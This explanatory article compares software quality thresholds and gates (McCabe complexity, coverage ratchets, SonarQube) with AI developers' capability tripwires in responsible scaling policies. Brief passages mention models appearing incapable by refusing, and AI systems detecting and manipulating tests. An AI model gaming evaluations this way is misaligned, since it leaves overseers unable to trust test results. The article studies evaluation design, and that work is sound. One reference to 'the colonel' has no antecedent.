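# Quality thresholds in software and tripwires for AI safety: how they are set and how they are gamed

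## What a quality threshold and a tripwire are

A quality threshold is the minimum or maximum value that a software team allows for a metric. A metric is a number that a fixed procedure produces to represent a quality people care about, such as how thoroughly a team tests its program. Teams use thresholds to stop a product from getting worse and to improve it step by step. Since 2023, AI developers have also used thresholds to keep dangerous models from doing harm. They name a score in advance, called a tripwire, and promise extra safeguards, a delay or a halt if a model reaches it. The metric they use is a safety indicator, which measures something relevant to harm that an AI system can do, tends to do or has done.

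Both devices have five parts: a metric, a value, a schedule for measuring, a response, and someone with the authority to decide.

A software team might require at least 80% test coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that run during its automatic tests. Each time a programmer submits a change, a server rebuilds the program, runs the tests and computes the coverage. If it is 79.6%, the build fails, and the change stays out until the programmer adds tests. The team's lead picked the threshold and can waive it. Programmers call this kind of automatic check a quality gate. Some tools offer a milder version. Teamscale's *Evaluate Metrics using Thresholds* describes a code-analysis product that updates its metrics with every submitted change. Users set one value at which a metric turns yellow and another at which it turns red. An arrow beside each metric shows whether low or high values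 are good, so coverage gets a minimum threshold and the share of duplicated code gets a maximum. Lines of code get no threshold, presumably because a long program isn't necessarily bad.

An AI example is the first safety policy of Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models. One of its metrics was a model's success rate on tasks that test for autonomous replication, meaning the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive without human help. The value that triggered action was 50%. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a model reached the value before the matching safeguards were ready, training would pause. Before release, world-class experts also had to attack the model's defences and fail to get its help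 with a catastrophe. A Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for all this and reported every quarter to the board, which also had to approve changes to the policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the core of the rule. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, only with those safeguards in place.

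### Where they come from

The software device is half a century old. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a better way to tell when a piece of a program had grown too complicated to test. Companies at the time limited length: 50 lines at IBM, two pages at TRW. McCabe, who worked at the US National Security Agency, pointed out that 50 lines can hold 25 if-then statements in a row, which makes 2 to the power of 25, or about 33.5 million, possible routes through the code. Nobody would test more than a sliver of them. So McCabe proposed to count decisions instead of lines. Draw the program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the jumps between them as edges. Its cyclomatic complexity is then

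v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single routine. For ordinary, tidily structured code this comes to the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

McCabe set the limit at 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers had to calculate each module's complexity as they wrote it, and if it exceeded 10, they had to split off some of its functions or rewrite it. McCabe also had some evidence that the metric tracked a real quality. In a batch of 24 routines from a real-time graphics system, ten scored between 16 and 64. The project's members then explained that they had picked the batch because it gave them trouble, and their own ranking of the routines by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity. This evidence comes from one project, and it supports the metric more than the limit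 of 10. Later researchers derived limits in other ways.

AI developers arrived at their version in September 2023, when Anthropic's policy took effect on the 19th. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, describes such policies in general. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. Although METR published after Anthropic, Anthropic credited it with originating the framework. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

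Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called it an if-then commitment, a term from an earlier paper: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In his example, X is the ability to coach a would-be attacker through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

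*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" for the dangerous ability itself. It is clearer to call the ability a capability threshold and keep "tripwire" for the test score that triggers the response, because nobody can measure the ability directly. A conclusive test of whether a model can help novices build a weapon would have them build and release a real one. Developers instead test something easier and safer, such as whether the model can answer hard biology questions, and infer the ability from the results.

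The if-then form is attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous AI next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing. METR made this argument in 2023, on the condition that the tests are accurate enough.

### False alarms, misses and Goodhart's law

The two kinds of test error are false alarms, where the result is on the wrong side of the threshold but there is no problem, and misses, where the result is on the permitted side but there is a problem.

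Suppose a build requires tests to run 80% of a program's lines, and they run 800 of 1,000. If a programmer deletes 100 obsolete lines that the tests ran, coverage falls to 700 out of 900, or 77.8%, and the build fails although the program is tidier. This is a false alarm. The threshold can also miss bad code, because tests that run every line but check none of the results give 100% coverage even to a program full of faults. McCabe's paper has an example of each error. The limit of 50 lines missed the program with 33.5 million routes. The limit of 10 raised false alarms over one harmless construction, a long list of independent cases, which the projects allowed as an exception.

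An AI model can cause a false alarm by repeating answers to similar tasks from its training data, even if it couldn't do such tasks in practice. Misses come mostly from weak testing, when better prompts, extra tools or a little more training might have brought out the ability. Anthropic also warned in its 2023 policy that a model with safety training may refuse a dangerous task it can do, and so appear incapable of it.

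Mistakes can do more harm with tripwires than with software quality thresholds. A false alarm on code coverage takes up a programmer's afternoon, while one on a tripwire can hold back a product, and a miss could give anyone with an account expert advice on weapons. Developers therefore tend to set the tripwire some way below the score they believe to be dangerous. The distance between the two is the alert margin, and a wider margin means fewer misses but more false alarms. METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could promise tests that caught the early signs without going off constantly.

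Experience has partly confirmed that worry. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. It applied the safeguards anyway, in effect treating a doubtful result as an alarm. That is prudent inside one company, but as Anthropic conceded, it gives outsiders little reason to act.

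The errors so far have been honest ones, but measures also fail when people have a stake in the number. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Shape of Code's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) gives an example. A function with four either-or choices has a complexity of 5. If a programmer moves each choice into its own small function, the main function's complexity drops to 1 and each new function scores 2. Every function now looks simpler, but the program still has the same number of routes through it (16 if the choices are independent), and the total complexity, added up by McCabe's own rule, has risen from 5 to 9.

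McCabe told programmers to split up functions, and doing so makes code easier to read and test if each new function does a sensible job of its own, so splitting them isn't necessarily cheating. But a mindless split gets the same score as a thoughtful one. Threshold gaming means getting a value onto the right side of a threshold without making the improvement that the value is meant to indicate, and mindless splitting is one of its many forms.

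### Opposite directions of progress

Quality thresholds and tripwires differ more than the five parts suggest. As a software team improves, its numbers move away from the limit. For example, coverage climbs from 80% to 90% and complexity falls from 10 to 6. A good team can go months without noticing that a threshold exists.

As an AI model gets better, it moves towards its capability threshold. METR expected the ability to help with bioweapons to arrive alongside very useful abilities, such as in medical research, and Anthropic's first policy made the same point about dangerous models in general. The overlap is hard to avoid because customers will pay for a model that can carry out a long task without supervision, and a test of autonomous replication measures much the same skill.

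Developers should therefore expect to cross their capability thresholds, and Anthropic has. It switched on the safeguards of its third safety level for some models in May 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus, the company declared it had met another threshold, which concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A software company is unlikely to tell investors that its code has exceeded a complexity limit, but crossing a capability threshold can be read as a sales pitch as well as a warning.

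A tripwire also requires a different kind of response from a quality threshold. A programmer whose change fails the coverage gate writes more tests, which raises the number and fixes the problem without any separate protections. An AI developer whose model reaches a tripwire usually wants to keep the ability, so it doesn't try to lower the score. It changes the protections around the model, such as the security of its weights, the filters on its answers and the list of people who may use it. METR's outline of a good policy therefore gave protections their own heading, alongside limits, evaluation, response and accountability.

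A programmer who makes no effort over tests gets low coverage and a failed build, whereas an AI developer who makes no effort to draw out a model's abilities gets a low score, and the model passes. Anthropic tried to address this in its 2023 policy by requiring something close to the best available techniques for getting a model to perform, but the company responsible for making that effort also stood to lose from a high score.

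Competition puts pressure on AI safety tripwires in a way that has no real counterpart in disputes over test coverage. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth since 2023, still lists capability thresholds. For each one, it now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. The reasoning is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

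Some safety indicators measure a model's behavior rather than its ability. Suppose a developer requires that a model give dishonest answers to no more than 1% of a fixed set of questions. This is a maximum threshold much like McCabe's. Improving the model moves it further below the limit, customers also want that improvement, and after a breach the developer can retrain the model and watch the rate fall. Anthropic's current policy has a similar element. It says a safety case will probably need evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, but it sets no rate. One difference from McCabe's threshold is that a Fortran routine's complexity did not depend on whether it was being measured. AI systems, as the same policy acknowledges, may increasingly be able to detect a test and manipulate it.

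Thresholds on behaviour may also suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which tripwires handle badly. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for such risks, where it may be better to notice a bad trend and react than to commit in advance. A developer could notice such a trend by recomputing a model's dishonesty rate every week, much as a build server recomputes test coverage.

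## How the value of a software threshold is chosen

A team that wants to set a limit on a metric can ask an expert, look at how other programs score, or check which scores have been associated with faults in the past. McCabe's limit of 10 came from experience, and so did the limit of 200 on NPATH, a metric that counts the possible routes through a function. Asking an expert takes the least effort because it needs no data. A good expert can give reasons for the value, as McCabe did, but there is little to justify a limit of 10 over one of 12. Alves, Ypma and Visser (2010), in *Deriving Metric Thresholds from Benchmark Data*, also object that other people can't easily reproduce such a value or apply it beyond the projects the expert knew.

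### Reading a limit off other programs

An obvious alternative is to measure a lot of code and flag whatever is unusual. Erni and colleagues, whose work Alves and colleagues review, set the limit at

T = μ + σ

where μ is the mean of the metric and σ its standard deviation. If the values followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits people's heights, this would flag the top 16%. Software metrics don't follow one. In Vuze, a file-sharing program, 66% of the methods (the name for routines in languages such as Java) have a complexity of 1, the lowest possible. The most complex method in the 100 programs that Alves and colleagues studied scored 911. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed: most values are small and a few are enormous. Those few drag the mean and the standard deviation upwards, so nobody can say in advance how much code the formula will flag.

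Alves and colleagues, who worked with the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch firm that assesses software, use percentiles instead. They record the complexity and the length in lines of every method in every program, then divide each method's length by the length of its program. One method in Vuze has a complexity of 17 and 119 lines, which is 0.036% of the program's 329,765 lines. They then add up the shares of all methods with the same complexity. Methods with a complexity of 17 make up 1.458% of Vuze. They average these shares over all the programs, giving each program equal weight, and the average for a complexity of 17 is 0.658%. Then they add up the averages from the lowest complexity to the highest. Finally, they pick some percentages and use the complexity at which the running total reaches each one as a threshold.

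They weight methods by lines of code because most methods are trivial. In Vuze, methods with a complexity of 1 make up two-thirds of all methods but only 18% of the lines. If each method counted equally, nearly all the variation in complexity would fall in the last few percentiles.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the benchmark has only two programs, A with 100 lines and B with 1,000.

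| Complexity | Lines in A | Share of A | Lines in B | Share of B | Average share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 300 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 30% | 300 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 12 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 200 | 20% | 10% | 100% |

The three limits are 3, 6 and 12, the complexities at which the running total reaches 70%, 80% and 90%. If the analyst had pooled all 1,100 lines, B would have counted ten times as much as A, and the limits would have been 6, 12 and 25.

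The real benchmark had 82 Java programs and 18 in C#, a similar language, with almost 12 million lines between them. The shortest had about 3,000 lines and the longest nearly 800,000. Most belonged to the firm's clients, and 23 were open-source. Alves and colleagues left out test code, which is usually very simple, and code that other programs had generated, which is usually very complex, because either would have shifted the limits. They got these risk bands:

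| Metric | Low risk | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a method | up to 6 | 7–8 | 9–14 | over 14 |
| Lines in a method | up to 30 | 31–44 | 45–74 | over 74 |
| Parameters of a method | up to 2 | 3 | 4 | over 4 |
| Methods in a file | up to 29 | 30–42 | 43–73 | over 73 |
| Incoming dependencies of a file | up to 10 | 11–22 | 23–56 | over 56 |

The firm uses the bands to decide what to fix first and to compare whole programs. About a quarter of the code in Vuze, a file-sharing program, was in the worst band for complexity, compared with 5% in LimeWire, another file-sharing program.

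Alves and colleagues wanted a method based on data rather than expert opinion, and they mostly got one, but someone still has to choose the percentiles. They chose 70%, 80% and 90% because programs hardly differ at low percentiles, while a limit at 99% might find nothing in many programs. For the number of parameters, they used 80%, 90% and 95% because programs barely varied below 80%. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how well a limit separates programs, not whether code above the limit causes trouble.

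A percentile shows how code compares with other code rather than how good it is. If every method in the benchmark became twice as complex, the limits would double and the same code would pass. If every programmer improved, about a tenth of the code would still land in the very-high-risk band once the limits were recalculated.

### Limits that allow exceptions

Heavy tails also make it unrealistic to apply one limit to every part of a program. In Java, a class groups methods with the data they work on, called attributes, and one class in the mapping library GeoTools has 907 attributes. Many of the classes with the most attributes just store constants, such as error messages. Other classes have a great many methods because a tool generated them or because they draw windows and buttons. Almost every large program has classes like these and would fail a strict limit, but splitting them up would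 often achieve nothing.

Oliveira, Valente and Lima (2014), in *Extracting Relative Thresholds for Source Code Metrics*, therefore add a second number to the limit. Their relative thresholds have the form

p% of the entities should have M ≤ k

where the entities are methods or classes, M is the metric, k is the limit and p is the smallest percentage that has to respect it. In their example, 85% of methods should have a complexity of at most 14. A program with 1,000 methods could then have 150 above 14, but not 151. They offered this one only to show the format, borrowing the 14 from Alves and colleagues.

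To derive values of their own they took 106 open-source Java programs and looked for the p and k with the lowest total penalty. One penalty applies to thresholds that too few real programs meet. If C is the percentage of programs that meet the threshold, the penalty is

(90 − C) / 90 when C is below 90, and otherwise 0.

The other applies to thresholds that are too lenient. For each program, they found the value that marks off the top tenth of its classes, and they called the median of these values MedianTail. The penalty is

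(k − MedianTail) / MedianTail when k is above MedianTail, and otherwise 0.

For the number of attributes in a class, MedianTail was 9. The pair p = 85% and k = 17 had no first penalty, because every program had at least 85% of its classes at or below 17 attributes, but its second penalty was (17 − 9) / 9, or 0.89. Five pairs had neither penalty. Choosing the highest p among these, and then the lowest k, gave the rule that 80% of classes should have at most 8 attributes.

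Of the 106 programs, 98 complied. JTOpen, which lets Java programs communicate with IBM's AS/400 computers, was one of the eight that didn't. It had 414 classes over the limit, mostly because it had to implement the computers' communication protocol. Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, so JTOpen's failure to comply looks like a false alarm.

They also acknowledge a "staircase effect", in which a program just short of the required percentage can pass after somebody tidies up a single class, although the program as a whole is hardly any better. Every pass mark has this problem, but a relative threshold at least moves it from the individual class to the whole program, where one awkward class matters less.

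Different methods give very different limits, even for the same programs. *Extracting Relative Thresholds for Source Code Metrics* (Oliveira's doctoral thesis, 2015) applied both methods to the 106 programs. The relative threshold was that 80% of classes should have at most 16 methods, while the percentile method of Alves and colleagues set its three limits at 29, 42 and 77. Weighting by lines probably explains much of the gap, since long classes tend to have many methods. The choice of programs also matters, though usually less. When Oliveira recalculated the relative thresholds for particular types and sizes of program, k mostly moved by no more than 20%, but for one metric of dependence between classes it rose by over 30% among software tools.

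### A catalogue of ready-made limits

Few teams will collect 100 programs to set one limit. Filó, Bigonha and Ferreira published a catalogue of limits for 18 metrics in 2015 and tested it more thoroughly in *Evaluating Thresholds for Object-Oriented Software Metrics* (2024). The values come from 111 open-source Java programs with more than 1.6 million methods. Each metric has two cut-off points, which divide its values into "Good/Common", "Regular/Casual" and "Bad/Uncommon". For most metrics the cut-offs are the 70th and 90th percentiles, which they chose partly by looking at graphs and partly because Alves and colleagues had used percentiles. Where these percentiles made little sense for a metric, they relied mainly on the graph.

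For complexity, the cut-offs are 2 and 4, whereas Alves and colleagues had 6 and 14 at the same two percentiles. The two studies used different programs, and Filó and colleagues, unlike Alves and colleagues, counted each method once, however long it was. As a result, a method with a complexity of 5 is "bad" in the catalogue but low-risk in the Dutch firm's bands, and McCabe would have accepted it. The label "Good/Common" adds to the confusion, because a value can be common without being good.

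Filó and colleagues tested the catalogue in three parts. First, they compared programs before and after their developers had reorganised them, assuming that this had improved them. In one update of JHotDraw, a toolkit for building drawing programs, the developers reorganised two packages (groups of classes) that were both in the bad range for number of classes. Afterwards there were 18 packages, and only two were in the bad range. In Eclipse, a large programming tool, the share of bad packages fell from 21% to 18%. Two metrics of dependence between packages also improved. A fourth metric, normalised distance, failed the test because its limits had rated both JHotDraw packages as good before the reorganisation. This is fairly weak support for the limits. If developers split two crowded packages into 18, most of them will have fewer classes, whether or not the new arrangement makes sense.

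For the second part they inspected code by hand. They drew ten methods at random from the 3,858 that were in the bad range for length, complexity, parameters and nesting at once, and they examined 16 classes that were in the bad range on eight metrics. Every one had design problems. This is unsurprising for the methods, since only 0.23% of all methods were in the bad range on all four metrics. They did not inspect any methods that had crossed only one limit, which is the case a programmer will usually meet. Filó and colleagues advise against judging code by a single threshold.

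The third part used JHotDraw again, as an example of good design. On each metric, about 85% or more of its 1,061 classes were outside the bad range, including 88% for the number of methods in a class. But if a limit is at the 90th percentile, about 90% of all classes will be on the right side of it, so an average program would have done about as well. The authors anticipate this objection but still regard the scores as a sign of quality. Their 2015 study provides better evidence because it included a comparison with a program known to be bad, a public organisation's system with an unusually high number of methods in the bad range.

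### Fitting a limit to recorded faults

The third way to choose a value begins with the harm. It needs a record of which classes turned out to have faults, something software teams collect routinely and AI developers, where the harm is a catastrophe, hope never to have. The analyst fits a curve, usually a logistic one, that gives the probability of a fault at each value x of the metric:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

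The data determine a and b. If r is the highest probability of a fault that the team will accept, then the limit is

x = (ln(r / (1 − r)) − a) / b

Suppose that a is −3 and b is 0.1. A team that accepts a 10% chance of a fault gets a limit of about 8, and one that accepts 20% gets a limit of about 16. The curve rises smoothly through both points, so its shape gives no reason to prefer either limit. Morasca and Lavazza take advantage of this by tying their thresholds to increasing levels of risk, from which a project manager can choose. This seems the most honest of the methods, because it requires a judgement about how much risk to take, which managers are at least used to making.

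Thresholds would be easier to choose if faults jumped at a certain value of a metric. Benlarbi and colleagues looked for such a jump in two telecommunications systems in 2000. According to Alves and colleagues, Benlarbi's team compared a model in which faults begin only above a threshold with one that had no threshold, and found no significant difference. In 2023, according to Filó and colleagues, Mei and others examined 3,268 releases of 65 Java projects and found a threshold effect for 26 of 62 metrics. So some metrics may have a natural limit, but most of those 62 don't appear to.

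Fitted limits also transfer poorly to other software. Shatnawi and colleagues fitted them with another method, the ROC curve, which shows how many faulty classes each possible limit would catch and how many sound ones it would wrongly flag. They got different limits for different releases of Eclipse. Arar and Ayan (2016), in *Deriving Thresholds of Software Metrics to Predict Faults on Open Source Software*, looked for general limits that would work across programs. Filó and colleagues report that the study tested 20 metrics on 37 versions of ten programs, and that seven metrics gave good results for predicting whether a class had any fault, while 11 gave acceptable results for predicting whether it had three or more.

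Class size complicates the choice of a threshold. A class with 2,000 lines has more room for faults than one with 50, and it will also score higher on most metrics. A complexity limit that seems to predict faults may therefore be little more than a limit on length. Researchers have known about this for two decades, but *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) describes the question of whether and when to control for size as still open.

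Even so, a limit fitted to faults should predict them better than a percentile does, and some evidence supports this. *Detection of Fault-Prone Classes Using Logistic Regression Based Object-Oriented Metrics Thresholds* (Hussain, Keung and colleagues, 2016) compared the two on version 1.5 of Ant, a tool for building Java programs. Fitted limits classified the program's classes more accurately, by 27% for the depth of inheritance and 15% for a metric of how weakly the parts of a class are related, but by only 2% for two other metrics. On public fault records, several limits based purely on the spread of scores have been less accurate than guessing at random. Filó and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 12 programs, by Bigonha and others, in which the catalogue's limits did help to predict faults, but they still list the link with faults as future work.

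### Maintenance cost

There is less evidence on maintenance cost. Alves and colleagues mention a study by Luijten and others, who found that developers resolved reported problems more efficiently in systems of higher technical quality. This finding is encouraging for measurement in general, but it can't show that 14 is a better limit for complexity than 10 or 20.

Oliveira tested relative thresholds more directly, with mixed results. In five Java programs, developers changed the classes above the limits more often than those below, though again the classes above were bigger. Among 26 software tools, those that broke the thresholds had no higher density of "bad smells", patterns in code that suggest poor design. The five tools with the most smells per class all met the thresholds.

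Oliveira also surveyed developers, using thresholds derived from 79 programs in Pharo, a version of the Smalltalk language. Nine of the programs broke the thresholds on at least two metrics. Oliveira wrote to 25 of their maintainers, and 11 replied. On balance, they found four of the nine harder to maintain than other programs they worked on, three about the same and two easier. Five Pharo experts separately named seven programs that they considered well written. All seven met the thresholds for attributes, methods and complexity, but five broke the one for dependence on other classes by a wide margin. In one of the five, only 24% of classes were within the limit, when the threshold required 80%. The measuring tool was probably at fault, because it counted every version of an inherited method as a separate dependency.

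A percentile or relative threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding which code to look at first, but it is weak evidence that the code is bad. A team that borrows a limit can test it on its own records by comparing faults per thousand lines in code above and below the limit. Using a rate also partly adjusts for differences in code size.

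## How thresholds make software improve in steps

After choosing a value, a team has to decide which code it applies to and whether it will ever change. The simplest rule is a fixed limit on the whole program, enforced by a quality gate. Quality gates are older than automatic builds. *A DSL for Defining Feature-Level Quality Constraints* (Haindl and Plösch, 2022) traces them to Cooper's stage-gate process, in which a company checks a product against set criteria before starting the next phase of development.

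A fixed limit works best when the program is already close to it. Suppose a team requires 80% test coverage of a program with 100,000 lines. If coverage is 44%, every build fails until somebody writes tests for another 36,000 lines, and the team will probably turn the check off long before then. If coverage is 90%, programmers can add 12,500 lines with no tests at all and still pass.

Some teams therefore set a separate limit for each part of a program. A settings file by Ariya Hidayat for the data-analysis tool Metabase requires 78% coverage of the back end, which runs on the server, but only 35% of the front end, which runs in the user's browser. Separate limits make it possible to pass the gate, but a team that meets its limit has no reason to increase coverage further.

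### A gate on new code only

The second rule leaves old code alone and holds only new code to the standard. SonarQube, a popular code checker, works this way by default. It counts a line as new if somebody added or changed it after a starting point the team chooses, such as the last release. According to Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, which describes version 2026.5, the default gate has four conditions:

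- The change introduces no new issues, meaning violations of the checker's rules.
- Developers have reviewed all new security hotspots, which are pieces of code that might be risky. (Sonar is phasing these out.)
- Tests cover at least 80% of the new code.
- Duplicated lines make up no more than 3% of the new code.

A change fails if it doesn't meet every condition. SonarQube ignores the duplication condition until there are at least 20 new lines, and the coverage condition until there are at least 20 new lines to test. Otherwise, a four-line fix with one untested line would have 75% coverage and be blocked. Someone could get a series of 19-line changes through without tests, but the check on the main branch adds up all the new lines since the starting point.

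SonarQube now has a second built-in gate, for code that AI agents write. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* lists six conditions, including the same 80% and 3% thresholds. The gate is more lenient than the default in one respect, because it lets minor maintainability issues through. It also checks for risks in outside libraries, which an agent may install without anyone vetting them, but SonarQube skips that check if the customer hasn't paid for a separate security product.

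Sonar's *Improving code quality* argues that programmers fix problems more easily in code they have just written, and resent cleaning up other people's code. It also warns that teams start to ignore a gate that fails too often. Sonar sells the product, but Google's experience was similar. Digkas, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2020), in *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?*, cite a week in 2009 when Google asked its engineers to work through a code checker's warnings, and they fixed only 16%. Google's developers also considered 74% of the issues to be real problems when the checker raised them during compilation, but only 21% when the code was already in the shared codebase.

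Many teams never change the default. *Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (Nocera, Fucci and Scanniello, 2025) covers 321 active GitHub projects and 265 linked SonarQube projects whose settings were readable. Of those 265, 55% used Sonar's built-in gate, so Sonar in effect chose their threshold, and 45% used a customised one. The most common conditions overall applied to new code. The default settings may not be ideal. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, 40 practitioners tried to fix known security flaws with a code checker. Those who adjusted its settings dealt with 76% of the flaws, a 15% improvement over the default settings.

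### How fast the old problems fade

A gate on new code improves the whole program only as fast as new code replaces old. Take a program with 10 issues per 1,000 lines. Each year programmers replace 20% of the lines, and the new code has 2 issues per 1,000. After one year the density is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

and after t years it is

2 + 8 × 0.8^t

which gives about 4.6 after five years and 2.9 after ten. Nobody has to set time aside for cleaning up.

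This assumes that the replaced lines have the average density of issues. If half of the program is old code that nobody dares to touch, and only the other half gets replaced, the density after five years is 6.3, and it can never fall below 6. The formula also assumes that the program stays the same size. Suppose instead that it starts with a million lines and grows by 20% a year, with no old code removed. The density after five years is 5.2, which looks nearly as good, but the number of issues has risen from 10,000 to about 13,000.

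Digkas and colleagues tested whether real programs behave like this. They analysed 56,890 commits, or saved changes, in 27 open-source Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They measured technical debt, the extra future work that shortcuts in code create. SonarQube estimates this debt as the minutes a programmer would need to fix the problems it finds, and dividing by the number of lines gives a density. In every project, new methods usually had a lower density than the program they joined, from 61% of revisions in Storm to 86% in Calcite.

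They then split each change in density into the parts due to new, modified and deleted methods. For new methods, the contribution is

(D + d) / (L + l) − D / L

where D and L are the debt and length of the program beforehand, and d and l are those of the new methods. If a program has 100,000 lines and 50,000 minutes of debt, its density is 0.5. Adding 1,000 lines with only 100 minutes of debt brings it down by 0.004, or less than 1%. Any single clean change makes little difference, so the effect depends on keeping it up for years.

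In most projects, whether density rose or fell was most closely linked to modified methods, then to new methods, with deleted methods well behind. The database Accumulo shows that adding clean methods doesn't guarantee lower density. Among revisions that combined new methods with other changes, density fell in 242, and the new methods helped in 195 of those. Density rose in 210 others. In 97 of these, the new methods were cleaner than the program, so changes to older methods must have outweighed them. SonarQube's rule partly addresses this by counting changed lines as new.

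Digkas and colleagues did not claim that clean new code caused the improvement, and they didn't compare projects with and without a quality gate, so the study is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the gate. In the nine projects whose board meetings often discussed code quality, the share of cleaner commits was 5 percentage points higher on average, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Written guidelines for contributors made no significant difference. Perhaps attention from managers matters more than a document, though managers of projects with clean code may just be more inclined to discuss it.

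### The ratchet

A ratchet covers the whole program but starts from wherever it is now. For a minimum threshold, the update rule is

next limit = the larger of the present limit and the latest value

and for a maximum threshold it is the smaller of the two. If coverage is 44% and then rises to 47%, the limit becomes 47%. A change that would bring it back to 46% fails, and the limit stays where it was.

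DevX's *Small Steps Lead to Big Improvements in Java Code Quality* explains how one team set this up. Its test coverage was so low that the usual advice to aim for 75% or 85% was no use, and the team leader didn't want to keep raising a lower target whenever the developers got close to it. So the build script took the coverage of the last successful build, rounded it down to a whole percentage, and failed the next build if its coverage was below that figure. Rounding down left a little slack, since coverage could slip from 44.9% to 44% and still pass.

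Within a week, coverage had improved by 30 percent, "albeit from a very modest baseline", and programmers who had avoided writing tests were proud of the rising number. This is one team's account of a single week, probably its easiest. A ratchet also resembles the colonel more than DevX acknowledges, because the bar rises every time the team does well, though the programmers raise it themselves.

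The main problem with a ratchet is that it blocks harmless dips. The programmer mentioned earlier deleted 100 obsolete lines from a 1,000-line program, which cut its coverage from 80% to 77.8%. A fixed limit of 75% would allow the change, but a ratchet would reject it because coverage had already reached 80%. To pass, the programmer must write tests for 20 unrelated lines or keep the obsolete ones.

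In *Project coverage decrease on deleted line*, a post on the forum of the test coverage reporting service Codecov, adiroiban described a change to the program towncrier that removed one useless line and lowered the reported coverage. Codecov later admitted that failing such changes was "effectively punishing developers for improving the codebase".

Codecov's *Removed Code Behavior* explains its remedy with a small example. Tests cover 9 of a program's 10 lines. A programmer deletes three tested lines and adds one tested line, leaving 7 of 8 lines covered, so coverage drops from 90% to 87.5%. By default, Codecov now removes the deleted lines from the old figure before comparing. The old figure becomes 6 of 7, or 85.7%, and the change counts as an improvement. In the larger example, the old figure becomes 700 of 900, the same as the new one, and the change passes. Teams can instead choose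 to pass any change whose own lines are all tested, or any change that only deletes lines, as long as coverage hasn't shifted unexpectedly elsewhere. They can also turn the correction off.

Hidayat's file for Metabase handles the same problem more crudely by letting coverage drop by up to 5%. Unlike Codecov's adjustment, this also allows some new code without tests. It is safer to measure such an allowance from a fixed target, as Metabase does, or from the best value so far. If a team measures it from the previous build, coverage can fall a little with each build without ever failing the gate.

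Ratchets also work badly with metrics that vary by chance. Suppose a web page takes between 180 and 220 milliseconds to load, depending on how busy the test server is. A ratchet on loading time will soon settle near 180, the luckiest result so far, and then block most later changes even if the code is just as fast. Averaging several runs or allowing a small margin would help.

### More than pass or fail

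A pass/fail gate doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large failure. Yoder and Wirfs-Brock (2014), in *QA to AQ Part Two*, recommend a landing zone, which gives each quality three values. The minimum is what the team can accept, the target is what it expects to achieve at reasonable cost, and the outstanding value would take significant effort to reach. In their invented example of a loan-processing system, the three values for throughput are 50,000, 70,000 and 90,000 transactions a day. A team could then accept 55,000 in exchange for more accurate data, for example, knowing that this is above the minimum but 15,000 below the target.

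They suggest that one well-informed person propose the values and a small group challenge and agree on them. In one real project, the chief business architect made the first proposal. The minimum throughput had to beat the existing system's, or there would have been no point in building a new one. The other two values were extrapolated from what the existing system could do.

Unlike a ratchet, a landing zone can move in both directions. A team may raise the minimum if it finds that a simple adjustment speeds up the system, or lower it and release a slower product if it is short of time. Yoder and Wirfs-Brock regard lowering the minimum as a conscious choice, not a defeat. That is reasonable for the speed of a loan system, but a minimum does little to constrain a team if the people about to miss it can lower it.

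Another approach combines grades into a single result. Haindl and Plösch describe a scheme by Deniz that gives each metric 100 points for a success, 50 for a warning and 0 for a failure, then averages them. Three successes and a failure average 75, halfway between a warning and a success. Averaging suits minor flaws that can offset each other, but not a serious security hole. SonarQube avoids this problem by failing the gate if any condition is broken.

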